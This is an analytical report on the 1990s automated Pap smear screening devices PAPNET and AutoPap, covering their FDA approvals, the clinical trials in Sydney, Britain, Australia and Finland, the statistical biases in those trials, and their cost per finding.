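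The panel heard two main results, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* (1995). In a set of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. The newspaper gave no false alarm rate for the other 713. The company also looked for smears that laboratories had wrongly called normal, and found them in 72 of 228 women who were later found to have serious disease. Laurie Mango of Neuromedical said the machine could have led to a diagnosis at least a year earlier for 92% of these women.

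The study of the 228 women appeared in a journal as *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* (1997), by Koss, Sherman and colleagues. Koss, the lead author, had written about the workload of screeners in 1989. Ten laboratories searched their files for earlier smears from women with biopsy-proven high-grade lesions or invasive cancer, although the newspaper had described all the women as having cancer. The laboratories found 487 smears they had reported as normal, and added 9,666 other consecutive normal smears as controls. The number of laboratories and the 72 cases match what the company and the FDA had reported, so this is almost certainly the main study behind the application.

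Using PAPNET, reviewers reclassified 98 of the 487 smears as abnormal. These smears came from 72 women, 32% of the total. For 28 of them, the most definite finding was atypical cells, a category described in the paper as debatable. The other 44 women, 19% of the total, had smears that showed a low-grade lesion or worse. Mango's estimate that nearly all the women could have been diagnosed earlier assumes that doctors would have promptly followed up even the doubtful findings and found the lesion when they did.

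Reviewers also found low-grade lesions or worse in 127 of the 9,666 control smears, or 1.3%, which was less expected. If the ten laboratories were typical, more than 600,000 of the country's 48 million normal reports a year would have missed such lesions, about 50 times the number of women who developed cervical cancer. Many of these lesions would have gone away, and a later smear would have caught others. The study could not show which of the 127 women PAPNET would have helped.

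The study also did not compare PAPNET directly with unaided human screeners. Koss and colleagues calculated that PAPNET raised the detection of definite lesions among the controls by 25% and increased the yield of quality control rescreening about fivefold, but they compared these results with the past performance of several of the laboratories. In a fairer test, unaided cytotechnologists who knew that their work was under study would have examined the same slides. Some of the missed cells might have been obvious to anyone who looked again carefully.

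The panel nevertheless voted unanimously for approval. One member, the pathologist Stuart Bentley, said that PAPNET would not "revolutionize things" but would "evolutionize them." Another, the gynecologist Thomas Sedlacek, thought it could increase the detection of suspicious smears by up to 30%. The panel stressed that doctors should use PAPNET only to check an existing diagnosis.

The approved use was correspondingly narrow. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) describes the machine as an aid in rescreening smears "previously reported as negative," and as an addition to all the quality control already required of laboratories. This probably explains why the FDA accepted a study of archived slides that, by its own guidance, could show only feasibility. A person had already read every slide that PAPNET would process, so if the machine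 missed a lesion, the woman kept the normal report she would have had anyway. The main danger was an unnecessary follow-up. But the restriction meant that a laboratory that bought PAPNET testing still had to reread at least 10% of its normal slides under the microscope. NetMed's *Form 10-K* (1997), an annual report from a company that sold PAPNET testing in several states, says that laboratories ran the test when a doctor, patient or insurer specifically requested it.

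According to The Gray Sheet, the FDA let Neuromedical make a stronger claim in October 1996. The company could now advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many false negatives as manual re-examination of the same number of smears. The supporting study had more than 16,000 patients. The claim implies that a person rereading the same number of slides would find no more than 14% as many errors as PAPNET, which is surprisingly few for a trained reader. Either routine rereading was nearly useless, or people using PAPNET were more willing to call a borderline slide abnormal. A count of reclassified slides can't show which.

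The 30% estimate was also repeated without its qualification. NetMed told its investors that PAPNET increased detection by "up to 30%," but Rutenberg, by then chief executive of Neuromedical, told the journalist Julie Edgar that the company's "FDA-approved clinical claim" was that PAPNET would increase the number of abnormal smears a laboratory found each day from 100 to 130.

### AutoPap as a way to choose slides

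NeoPath applied five months after Neuromedical but reached the market about six weeks sooner. The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath Targeting AutoPap 300 QC Cervical Cytology Reader to 5-6 Largest Labs* (1995) reported that approval took seven months from application, compared with more than 13 for PAPNET, and called AutoPap the first device of its kind on the American market.

FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limits the device to conventional smears that a screener has already judged normal and adequate. Laboratories could use it to replace the random part of the required recheck, but not the rereading of slides from high-risk women. In Vivo (1996), a business magazine for the medical industry, emphasized this difference from PAPNET, which only added to the work laboratories already had to do. In March 1996 the Health Care Financing Administration, the federal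 agency that enforced the laboratory rules, confirmed that it would accept slides chosen by AutoPap for the random part of the recheck.

NeoPath tested AutoPap much as laboratories would use it. In *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997) collected slides at six centers, each supplying up to 150 consecutive slides a day that had been read as normal, for a total of 14,914. They ran every slide through the machine, and cytotechnologists then rescreened them all to find the abnormal ones. The 10% of slides that the machine ranked highest contained 35% of all the false negatives and 52% of those that were LSIL or worse. A random 10% would contain about 10% of each.

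This was a clear improvement, and the prospective design makes it more convincing than the archive study of PAPNET, although Patten worked for NeoPath. It was also well short of the 70% to 80% in other figures from the late 1990s, which were based on letting the machine select up to 15% of slides. About half of the more serious errors would still have been reported as normal. The trial also could not count errors that people missed twice, because the rescreening relied on people.

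### AutoPap and the slides no one would read

NeoPath next sought approval for AutoPap to examine slides before any person did and to clear the lowest-ranked quarter without a human reading. In September 1996, the panel recommended against approval. The Gray Sheet reported that the members had asked for new prospective studies comparing AutoPap's review of slides with cytologists'.

The higher standard made sense because AutoPap's mistakes would now have different consequences. When it missed a lesion in a recheck, it failed to correct a human screener's error. If it missed one in primary screening, the slide would go straight to the archive without anyone reading it, and no one would notice the mistake.

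It is also hard to prove that such errors are rare. Suppose a study has 25,000 slides, the machine clears 6,250 of them, and experts find no abnormal slide in that group. Statisticians estimate the highest error rate compatible with a count of zero by dividing three by the number of slides, which gives 0.048% here. If the machine cleared a quarter of the country's 50 million smears, that rate would mean 6,000 abnormal slides a year that no person saw. People would have missed some of those too, so the panel wanted a comparison with ordinary practice rather than a perfect score.

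AutoPap's consistency could make its errors more harmful. Alan Nelson, NeoPath's chief executive, told The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory executives, that its results were 99.6% repeatable. Repeatability helps when the machine is right, but if it systematically ranks some kind of lesion too low, a woman with that lesion could get a false normal report year after year. With human screening, a different cytotechnologist might catch the lesion on her next smear.

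NeoPath added the new data to its application in August 1997. Japan had approved AutoPap for primary screening that March, and Neuromedical said its European customers could use PAPNET for any clinical purpose. At the end of the year, however, the CDC still listed both machines as approved only for rescreening in the United States.

#### The second study

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of handling the same slides. Laboratories first processed the slides as usual, including the random 10% recheck. They then ran the slides through AutoPap and archived the lowest-ranked 25% as normal. Cytotechnologists screened the remaining 75% with a report of each slide's ranking, and about 15% of the slides, those ranked highest, got a second reading. If the two methods produced different results for a slide, a further review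 decided which was right.

Sources disagree about the size of the study. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* (1998) reports more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, while Medtech Insight's *In Brief* (1998) cites a company figure of about 31,500. The larger number may include slides that the machine could not process or that the laboratories later excluded, but neither publication explains the difference.

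The AutoPap method found significantly more abnormal slides than ordinary practice, whether the researchers counted everything from ASCUS upward or only LSIL and worse. It identified unsatisfactory slides equally well and had better specificity. High-grade lesions, which matter most, fall within both groupings, but milder changes are much more common and would have influenced the totals most.

Reviewing only the disagreements was efficient and fair to both methods, but it made each look more sensitive than it was. In a hypothetical set of 100 abnormal slides, both methods find 70, AutoPap alone finds 12, ordinary practice alone finds 5, and both miss 13. AutoPap finds 82 in total and ordinary practice finds 75, and the 13 shared misses don't affect that difference. But nobody reviews those 13, so AutoPap appears to have found 82 of 87 abnormal slides, or 94%, when it found 82 of 100, or 82%.

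The harder problem is that the study changed several things at once. Under the rules that the FDA eventually approved, a laboratory with 10,000 eligible slides would handle them roughly like this:

| | Ordinary practice | With AutoPap |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without a human reading | 0 | up to 2,500 |
| First reading by a person | 10,000 | at least 7,500 |
| Second reading | about 960, chosen at random | at least 1,500, ranked highest |
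| Total human readings | about 10,960 | about 9,000 |

The ranked recheck could produce a better overall result even if clearing a quarter of the slides did some harm. To take invented figures, suppose 400 of 10,000 slides are abnormal and first readers catch three quarters of those they read. In ordinary practice, they find 300 and the random recheck finds up to 10 more, for a total of up to 310. With AutoPap, suppose 8 of the 400 are missed because they fall in the cleared quarter. First readers catch 294 of the other 392, and if the ranked recheck finds half of the remaining 98, the total is 343. But first readers would have caught 6 of the 8 slides that AutoPap cleared, so those 6 women are worse off. Having people read every slide and keeping the ranked recheck would help them too, but the machine would no longer save the labor it was supposed to save.

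NeoPath limited this risk by requesting a rate of only 25%. The lowest-ranked slides are the least likely to be abnormal, and raising the rate would add progressively riskier ones. Nelson said the company had deliberately requested less than the highest rate it thought AutoPap could handle, because at 25% the machine was demonstrably superior. He expected to win approval for higher rates as the algorithms improved.

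On January 28, 1998, the panel voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* (1998). The FDA agreed on May 5, 23 months after receiving the application. The agency's statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), allowed AutoPap to clear up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully and required it to select at least 15% for a second manual review. American laboratories could now, for the first time, report a Pap smear as normal without anyone having looked at it. They could use AutoPap only on conventional smears and had to keep slides they designated as high risk out of the system.

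Neuromedical wanted the same permission for PAPNET. According to Oncology's *US Clinical Trial of New Cervical Cancer Detection System to Begin* (1998), the company started a trial at several centers and expected to finish in early 1999. It went bankrupt that year, and PAPNET never won American approval for primary screening.

PAPNET's original approval remained in effect for a decade after the company was gone. The FDA lists the withdrawal date as June 4, 2009, and gives no reason. A company can give up an approval for a product it no longer sells, so the withdrawal alone is not evidence that the agency had found PAPNET unsafe or ineffective. By then, BD Diagnostics of Durham, North Carolina, held the approval. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database also lists BD Diagnostics as the holder of AutoPap's approval.

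## Did PAPNET find disease that people had missed?

PAPNET led reviewers to abnormal cells on slides that laboratories had reported as normal. It is less clear whether a second person with a microscope would have found as many. In the early studies, which used old slides, PAPNET appeared to perform very well. Later studies compared the two methods on the same slides, or followed women until some developed cancer, and found little or no difference in accuracy.

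### Old smears from women who later became ill

In 1994 Koss and colleagues tested PAPNET as a quality control tool. The same year another group, including Sherman and Neuromedical's Laurie Mango, used it to reexamine smears that laboratories had called negative, from women later diagnosed with a high-grade lesion or cancer. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) cites Koss's work as evidence that PAPNET could detect abnormalities people had repeatedly missed, but describes earlier research as mostly small studies of archived slides.

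The 1997 study by Koss and colleagues used the same approach on 487 old smears from 228 women, with no unaided rereading for comparison.

Rereading these slides was bound to look productive, because every woman in the group had serious disease and at least one normal report. The researchers had in effect selected for screening failures. Reviewers reclassified 98 of the 487 smears, or one in five. When a Sydney laboratory used PAPNET on its ordinary normal slides, reviewers reclassified one in 205. A laboratory that expected to reclassify one in five in routine work would have overestimated the yield about fortyfold.

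The method also left out women whose missed lesions had gone away, or whose next smear had revealed them in time. A laboratory that rereads all its normal slides will find many such lesions, and finding them earlier does the women little good. Each woman also contributed about two old smears on average, and one abnormal smear was enough to count her as someone PAPNET could have helped.

### 54,658 normal smears in Sydney

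Farnsworth and colleagues worked at a large private laboratory in Sydney and had no financial connection with Neuromedical. Between January 23 and September 30, 1995, the laboratory received 60,317 smears and screened them all by microscope as usual. It then sent every slide it had called normal or unsatisfactory, and a random sample of the abnormal ones, to Hong Kong for scanning. Cytologists in Sydney reviewed the 128 pictures of each slide without knowing the original result.

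Of the 54,658 smears that the laboratory had called normal, 266 became abnormal after the PAPNET review:

| New report | Smears | Per 1,000 normal smears |
|---|---|---|
| ASCUS | 32 | 0.6 |
| LSIL | 217 | 4.0 |
| HSIL | 17 | 0.3 |
| All abnormal | 266 | 4.9 |

The laboratory had already found 3,840 abnormal smears by microscope, so the rescreening increased the total by 7%. Biopsies confirmed a high-grade lesion in 15 of the 17 women with a new HSIL report. Of the other two, one had a low-grade lesion and one was lost to follow-up. Biopsies also found high-grade lesions in seven women whose new reports had been milder, for a total of 22, or one for every 2,500 slides rescreened. This is good evidence that the rescreening helped some women, since all 22 would otherwise have kept a normal report.

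The milder findings in 249 women are harder to assess. The laboratory recommended colposcopy for only 31 of the 217 women with LSIL, so the other 186 had no planned biopsy. Farnsworth and colleagues concluded that the extra detection had not reduced specificity, but they couldn't know how many of those 186 reports were false alarms.

In the study's random sample of abnormal slides, PAPNET reviewers flagged all 122 high-grade smears and both cancers. But they called 98 of the 807 low-grade smears (12%) and 14 of the 91 ASCUS smears (15%) normal. If these rates held for all the abnormal smears the laboratory found in those months, reviewers using PAPNET alone would have called about 430 of them normal, more than the 266 that PAPNET added. Some of the 430 may have been normal, since experts often disagree about mild changes, but the same applies to many of the 266.

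The balance was better for high-grade lesions. PAPNET missed none of 122, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed 11 of the laboratory's 432 high-grade smears, fewer than the 17 gained. But nobody in Sydney reread the normal slides by microscope alone. The study compared one human reading with the same reading plus another, and a second reading usually finds something, so some of the gain may not have been due to PAPNET.

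### Reading the same slides both ways

A fairer test gives each method one chance at each slide. Willis, Barton and colleagues searched for such tests in *Cervical screening programmes* (2005), a review for Britain's National Health Service. They required that both methods be tested on the same slides under similar conditions and that the results be checked against an independent standard. Only two studies published by the end of 2000 met all their criteria, and relaxing two criteria added five more. An earlier US federal review had found no study of PAPNET or AutoPap that met its standards.

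Both accepted studies used PAPNET for primary screening. In one, Sherman and colleagues (1998) compared it with ordinary screening on 7,323 smears from Guanacaste, Costa Rica. Costa Rican staff read the slides by microscope, while an American team reviewed the PAPNET pictures, so any difference in results could have come from the teams rather than the methods. The pathologist who oversaw the PAPNET reading may also have made the final decision on the true diagnosis, and industry sponsored the study.

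Doornewaard and colleagues (1999), in Utrecht, avoided most of these problems. Four screeners read the same 6,063 smears by both methods. The smears were mainly from 1988, and the researchers used a national pathology archive to see which women had developed CIN3 or cancer over the next seven years. This follow-up included women with normal smears, which is rare in this field. However, the researchers assembled the slides from files, with far more disease than a laboratory would normally see.

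The largest of the early comparisons was PRISMATIC, a trial in southeast England that the health service's research program sponsored in 1997. The PRISMATIC Project Management Team (1999), in *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears*, reported on 21,700 routine smears that screeners examined by both methods. Willis and colleagues could use 20,008 of them. The table gives their calculations for all three studies, counting a smear as flagged if its report was a low-grade lesion or worse:

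| Study | Disease to be found | Sensitivity, PAPNET | Sensitivity, microscope | Specificity, PAPNET | Specificity, microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | High-grade lesion or worse | 60.5% | 76.3% | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| Utrecht | CIN3 or worse within seven years | 61.5% | 63.4% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| PRISMATIC | Moderate abnormality or worse | 83.2% | 82.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

None of the differences in sensitivity is statistically significant, although the one in Costa Rica is large. PAPNET had significantly better specificity in Costa Rica and in PRISMATIC. Its supporters had led people to expect the opposite, promoting the machine as a way to find more lesions, perhaps with more false alarms.

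The Costa Rican result also depended heavily on how abnormal a smear had to look to count as positive. Of the 114 women with high-grade lesions or cancer, the PAPNET readers reported at least atypical cells in 98 and the microscope readers in 91. But the PAPNET readers called only 56 of the smears high-grade, compared with 77 for the microscope readers. The two countries' readers may simply have used the categories differently.

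#### How specificity came to be 42%

The published summary of PRISMATIC gives quite different figures: a sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 77% for PAPNET, and a sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 42% for conventional screening. A specificity of 42% would mean that conventional screening gave 58% of healthy women an abnormal report. No laboratory could work with that many false positives, and British laboratories at the time reported about 82% of all smears as negative.

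The selection of smears for independent review explains this. The trial calculated both measures against the reviewers' findings, and the reviewers saw 2,906 abnormal smears but only 298 negative ones. If both methods had passed a healthy woman's smear, by far the most common case, she had less than a 2% chance of being included in the calculation. Most of the healthy women included were there because at least one method had wrongly flagged their smears as abnormal.

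Willis and colleagues included the remaining smears in the calculation. Counting even borderline changes as abnormal, they obtained a specificity of 98.6% for PAPNET and 96.5% for conventional screening. The reviewed smears alone had given 77% and about 42%. The two sets of figures are consistent if the reviewers judged about 1,000 of their smears to be normal, of which PAPNET had flagged some 230 and conventional screening some 585. The specificities differ because the first calculation sets these false alarms against all of the trial's roughly 16,700 normal smears, and the second against only the 1,000 that were reviewed.

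So the advantage was two percentage points, not 35, though it was still worth having. Out of every 1,000 women with normal smears, 14 would get a false alarm with PAPNET and 35 with the microscope. But experts judged these alarms false by looking at the same glass slides, so some of the women may still have had lesions. Willis and colleagues also noted that it was unclear from the published report whether the screeners for one method knew the results of the other.

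The 298 negative smears were the trial's only check on lesions that both methods had missed. Reviewers found that three were abnormal, including one with moderate changes or worse. At those rates, the 17,000 or so smears that both methods had passed would include about 170 abnormal ones, nearly 60 of them with moderate changes or worse. But the estimate of 60 is based on a single smear, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

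*Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* (Kmietowicz, 1999), in the *British Medical Journal*, reported that PAPNET could be in place in the United Kingdom by the end of that year. The headline was fair for false alarms, but the trial showed no improvement in finding lesions, which is what most readers would have taken "accuracy" to mean.

#### The Australian crossover trial

Farnsworth later joined a larger Australian team for a stricter test. In *A randomized crossover trial of PAPNET for primary cervical screening*, Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues (2004) had 21,747 smears read both manually and with PAPNET. French (2004) reports in *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* that 20 cytologists did the manual readings and that the researchers randomized which method came first. In the earlier Sydney study, PAPNET had always come second.

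For only 372 smears, one method reported normal and the other reported CIN1 or worse. Two cytopathologists, who didn't know the earlier results, decided which of these showed CIN2 or worse. PAPNET had found four more true lesions than the microscope and raised two more false alarms. Its sensitivity was 1.3 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 5.8 points lower to 8.4 points higher. When the researchers included the available biopsy results, the difference shrank to 0.3 points.

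Reviewing only the disagreements was fair to both methods, as in the AutoPap trial of 1998, but the result was imprecise. A difference of four lesions was equal to 1.3 percentage points, which implies about 310 lesions in all. The confidence interval runs from 18 fewer lesions found with PAPNET to 26 more. The trial therefore rules out a gain of 30%, but a modest gain is still possible.

PAPNET's one statistically significant advantage was that readers judged fewer smears unsatisfactory with it (1.86%) than by microscope (2.13%), a difference of about 60 slides. French concluded that the methods were equally accurate and that laboratories should choose between them on cost.

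### Half a million women in Finland

All these studies counted lesions, most of which would never have become cancer. Anttila, Hakama and colleagues (2006), in *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, argued that a new method should have to prevent more cancers than the old one. If it only leads to more tests and treatments, it is no better. Testing whether a method prevents more cancers requires a very large trial with long follow-up.

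Finland could run a randomized trial because it already invited women aged 30 to 60 for a smear every five years and kept a national cancer register. Starting in 1999, its screening program randomly assigned a third of the invited women in participating areas to PAPNET and the rest to conventional screening. The trial could check the result of an early Dutch randomized study, which had reported that PAPNET found almost twice as many cancers and CIN3 lesions as conventional screening.

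The Finnish trial found little difference between screening with and without PAPNET. *A randomised public-health trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer in Finland* (Nieminen, Kotaniemi and colleagues, 2005) covered 330,445 smears and found similar rates of confirmed lesions with the two methods. After 777,144 invitations, *Randomized evaluation trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer* (Nieminen, Kotaniemi-Talonen and colleagues, 2007) reported 11% more confirmed precancers with PAPNET, with a confidence interval of 2% to 21%. In the earlier report, about four women in every 1,000 screened had a confirmed lesion, so 11% more would be about four extra lesions per 10,000 women.

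In *Cervical cancer patterns with automation-assisted and conventional cytological screening*, Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues (2010) followed 503,391 invited women for an average of 6.3 years. Women in the PAPNET group developed cervical cancer at the same rate as those in the conventional screening group (relative risk 1.00, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29).

The most direct evidence on missed disease is how many women developed cancer after a normal result. If PAPNET had caught dangerous lesions that people overlooked, fewer of the women it cleared should have developed cancer. Their risk was instead slightly higher, with a relative risk of 1.08 and a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.51. Cervical cancer is rare in Finland, so the estimate is imprecise and a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. But Finnish women normally waited five years for their next invitation, while yearly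 smears were common in the United States. The lack of a visible benefit is more informative in Finland because a missed lesion had more time to become dangerous.

### Why the studies disagreed

#### How well someone had read the slides before

Rescreening can find only what the first reader left behind. Suppose the first reading catches a share *p* of the abnormal slides, and a PAPNET review catches a share *r* of the rest. The number of abnormal slides found then rises by

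*r*(1 − *p*) / *p*

If PAPNET catches half of the abnormal slides that a laboratory's first readers miss (*r* = 0.5), it increases detection by 30% where those readers catch 62.5% of abnormal slides and by 7% where they catch 88%. Neuromedical's advertised "up to 30%" and Sydney's 7% could therefore reflect PAPNET working equally well in two laboratories. Another study that Farnsworth and colleagues cite found an increase of 16%.

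The Sydney cytologists read an average of 42 slides a day by microscope, while American rules allowed up to 100. PAPNET reviewers in Sydney found about four low-grade or more serious lesions per 1,000 smears reported as normal, compared with 13 per 1,000 among the American control smears in the 1997 study by Koss and colleagues. The difference might be because the American laboratories read smears faster or less well, or because the American reviewers were more willing to call a doubtful smear abnormal.

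Farnsworth and colleagues also thought that their staff became more careful at the microscope once they knew PAPNET would check their work. If so, the first reading improved and there was less left for PAPNET to find, so the 7% would understate PAPNET's effect. However, any thorough check on people's work might have had the same influence.

#### One reading or two

If any trained reader catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides, and each reader's misses are a matter of chance, a second reader will catch 16 of the remaining 20. The laboratory then finds 20% more abnormal slides, even though the second reader is no better than the first. Whichever reader goes second gets credit for the improvement.

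This probably accounts for much of the difference between the Sydney study and the crossover trial. PAPNET added 7% when it was used after a full human reading and almost nothing when it replaced one.

PAPNET might still have been a better second reader than another person. People tend to miss the same difficult slides, such as those with few abnormal cells, and a machine that searches differently may not. Testing this requires people to reread the same slides without PAPNET, and Willis and colleagues found only very small comparisons of this kind. In the larger one, Lerma and colleagues (1998) rescreened 163 smears in Barcelona. They identified 7 of 11 high-grade lesions with PAPNET and 5 by microscope. They also called 11 of the other 152 smears low-grade or worse with PAPNET, compared with 4 by microscope. The PAPNET readers had to decide from the pictures alone, without the usual return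 to the slide, so the study did not test the system as laboratories used it.

#### Who had a biopsy

In the Sydney study, the biopsies that counted toward PAPNET's results came only from women whose smears PAPNET had helped to reclassify, so every lesion they confirmed was a success for PAPNET. A lesion that both readings had missed could not appear in the results, because nobody had a reason to look for it. The study also did not report biopsies for the 112 abnormal smears in the sample that PAPNET reviewers had called normal, so any real lesions among those women did not count against PAPNET.

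Sensitivity at Utrecht was 61.5% with PAPNET and 63.4% by microscope, some 20 points lower than in PRISMATIC. Part of the gap is bias from less complete checking in PRISMATIC. PRISMATIC had only its 298 negative slides to check for missed disease, while Utrecht had seven years of records, which revealed lesions in women whose smears had looked normal. Other problems also lowered sensitivity at Utrecht. Some lesions must have developed after the smear, others had shed no cells onto the slide, and the stain on the old slides had faded. These problems affected both methods, so the comparison is still fair, and it shows almost no difference in sensitivity.

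In *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices*, a review for New Zealand's health service, Broadstock (2000) judged that the sensitivity and specificity of the new devices could not be estimated reliably. Broadstock called for studies that also checked women with normal results.

#### Which lesions counted

Of the 266 smears reclassified in Sydney, 94% were ASCUS or LSIL. Including all 266 gives a 7% increase in detection, but the increase for HSIL alone was 4%, or 17 added to 432. The New Zealand review found no evidence that any of the new devices detected more high-grade abnormalities. According to the review, regular screening would catch the vast majority of missed abnormalities at a later visit.

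A study that counts mild changes usually has more statistical power, because it has many more events to compare, but its results also depend more on the habits of individual readers. In Sydney, individual cytologists sent anywhere from 10% to 90% of slides back to the microscope for a limited recheck. In a Swiss study that Willis and colleagues reviewed, laboratories ran the same slides through PAPNET twice and different pathologists judged the pictures. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.34. Although PAPNET made the search more uniform, agreement between screeners in Utrecht was about the same with it (0.69) as without it (0.72).

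The published studies may also be unrepresentative. Willis and colleagues found 13 unpublished British studies of automated screening, two of them about as rigorous as the published ones they had accepted. They warned that the evidence could be highly susceptible to publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished.

### Finding more and reading faster

The evidence that PAPNET saved time is much better than the evidence that it found more disease. In PRISMATIC, screening and reporting a smear took an average of 10.4 minutes conventionally and 3.9 minutes with PAPNET. Willis and colleagues thought the exact size of the saving was debatable but had no doubt that it was substantial. In Sydney, cytologists reviewed an average of 126 slides a day with PAPNET, three times their rate at the microscope. The PRISMATIC times give similar results, working out at 43 slides by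 microscope and 115 with PAPNET over a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

These savings apply to laboratories that read slides slowly. A cytotechnologist working at the American limit, at 4.8 minutes a slide, would save less than a minute per slide with a method that took 3.9. The comparison is rough, because the British figure also covers reporting, but it suggests that the busiest American laboratories would have saved the least time.

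Neuromedical also couldn't offer laboratories better detection and faster reading at the same time. PAPNET found more abnormal smears when used after a full reading by microscope, but this took extra time. At the Sydney rates, the additional review increased the reading time per slide by a third, not counting any return to the microscope, and produced 7% more abnormal reports. PAPNET saved time when it replaced the first reading, but then it found only about as many abnormal smears as people did. The FDA had approved it only as an extra check, so American laboratories could not use it to save time.

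## Was computer rescreening worth its price?

In 1998 an American woman paid roughly $30 to $50 extra, depending on the laboratory, to have PAPNET recheck a normal smear. Early that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Checks of Pap Tests Worth It?* gave the price as about $40. In May, *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* compared about $50 for PAPNET with about $3 for manual rescreening. In November, Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reported that PAPNET added $30 to $40 and AutoPap $8 to $12 a slide. AutoPap cost less partly because it ran inside the laboratory, while PAPNET slides had to go to the company's scanning center.

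Rechecking slides by hand cost little. A cytotechnologist earning $50,000 a year, the top of the Los Angeles range in 1990, cost a laboratory about $25 an hour in salary, or just over $2 for a five-minute reading. When PAPNET replaced the first reading in the PRISMATIC trial, it saved 6.5 minutes a slide, worth $2.70 at that wage. Neither machine could recover its price by saving labor at those rates, although wages understate what the time was worth to a laboratory that couldn't fill its posts. PAPNET therefore had to justify its price by finding disease that people had missed.

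### Six findings in 5,478 smears

The best-known test of computer rescreening came from the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington. In *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998) used smears that Air Force clinics in the United States and Japan had taken in 1994 and 1995 from servicewomen and dependents aged 12 to 88. Screeners had already read every slide twice and found nothing worse than benign changes. A panel of three cytotechnologists and three pathologists made the final decision on doubtful cases.

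| Stage | Slides | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rescreened with PAPNET | 5,478 | 100% |
| Sent back to the microscope | 1,614 | 29% |
| Possibly abnormal cells | 448 | 8% |
| Reviewed by the panel | 11 | 0.2% |
| Reclassified as abnormal | 6 | 0.1% |

Five of the six reclassified smears were ASCUS. The sixth was AGUS, the equivalent category for doubtful gland cells, and the woman turned out to have a low-grade lesion. The rescreening found no high-grade lesions or cancers.

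Rescreening 5,478 slides produced six findings, or one per 913 slides. O'Leary and colleagues put the cost of each finding at $5,825 to $33,781, or $6.38 to $37 a slide. They expected one low-grade lesion for every three findings, or one per 2,739 slides, at a cost of $17,475 to $101,343. Follow-up of the six women had revealed only one such lesion, which doubles the cost per lesion to between $35,000 and $203,000.

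Both ends of these ranges are costs of PAPNET. Manual rescreening cost $1,065 for each abnormal smear found and $4,970 for each low-grade lesion, according to JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a news summary of the paper. The summary gave only the upper PAPNET figures and described the low-grade lesions as diagnoses of HPV. The Los Angeles Times made a larger error, describing the $100,000 as the cost of finding a case of cancer. The often-repeated statement that PAPNET cost 20 to 30 times more than manual rescreening refers to the cost of each finding, whereas the price per slide was 12 to 17 times higher.

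The comparison also put PAPNET at a disadvantage, because it could find only what two manual readings had missed. Andrew Panagy, Neuromedical's vice president of marketing and sales, replied that it was amazing PAPNET had found anything after them. At $3 a slide, the manual figure of $1,065 per finding implies one finding in every 355 slides. If PAPNET had gone first and found the same number, each finding would have cost about $13,100 at $37 a slide. That is less than half the published figure for PAPNET, but still 12 times the manual one.

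To match manual rescreening on cost per finding, then, PAPNET had to find about 12 times as many abnormal slides as a person did. The strongest claim that the FDA allowed the company to make was 7.1 times. At that rate each finding would have cost about $1,850, and a laboratory might reasonably have paid the difference to catch seven times as many errors. So the argument turned on how many errors were there to find, and this varied enormously between laboratories. The table applies the same $37 to two of the studies described earlier:

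| Slides rescreened with PAPNET | Slides per new abnormal report | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force clinics, already read twice | 913 | $33,781 |
| Sydney laboratory, 1995 | 205 | about $7,600 |
| Control smears from ten laboratories, 1997 study | 76 | about $2,800 |

The last row is the most favorable to PAPNET, even though it leaves out ASCUS. In Sydney, a biopsy-confirmed high-grade lesion turned up about once in 2,500 slides, so finding each one would have cost about $92,000 at the American price. The Air Force study was too small to provide much evidence about lesions this rare. At the Sydney rate, it would have been expected to find two, with about an 11% chance of finding none. Even the count of six is so small that, at $37 a slide, the true cost per finding could be anywhere from about $16,000 to $92,000.

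Panagy also complained that O'Leary's sample was "skewed" because military women were younger and healthier than the general population. O'Leary answered that the women ranged in age from 12 to 88 and included retirees, and that their access to care resembled that of any managed-care patient. But he admitted that he didn't know whether the difference mattered, and that laboratory quality varied without limit. George Lundberg, the editor of JAMA, was less cautious and concluded that "a prudent health care system" would not adopt the device widely.

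A community hospital that read 6,000 smears a year got a similar result without the double reading. Brotzman, Kretzchmar and colleagues (1999), in *Costs and outcomes of PAPNET secondary screening technology for cervical cytologic evaluation*, rechecked 1,200 negative smears there and found eight cases of ASCUS but no low-grade or high-grade lesions. The hospital paid $19 a slide, well below what patients elsewhere were paying, presumably because laboratories added their own charge. Using PAPNET to review a year's negative smears, about 5,400 slides, would have cost the hospital $102,600, compared with $11,977, or $2.22 a slide, for a second cytotechnologist.

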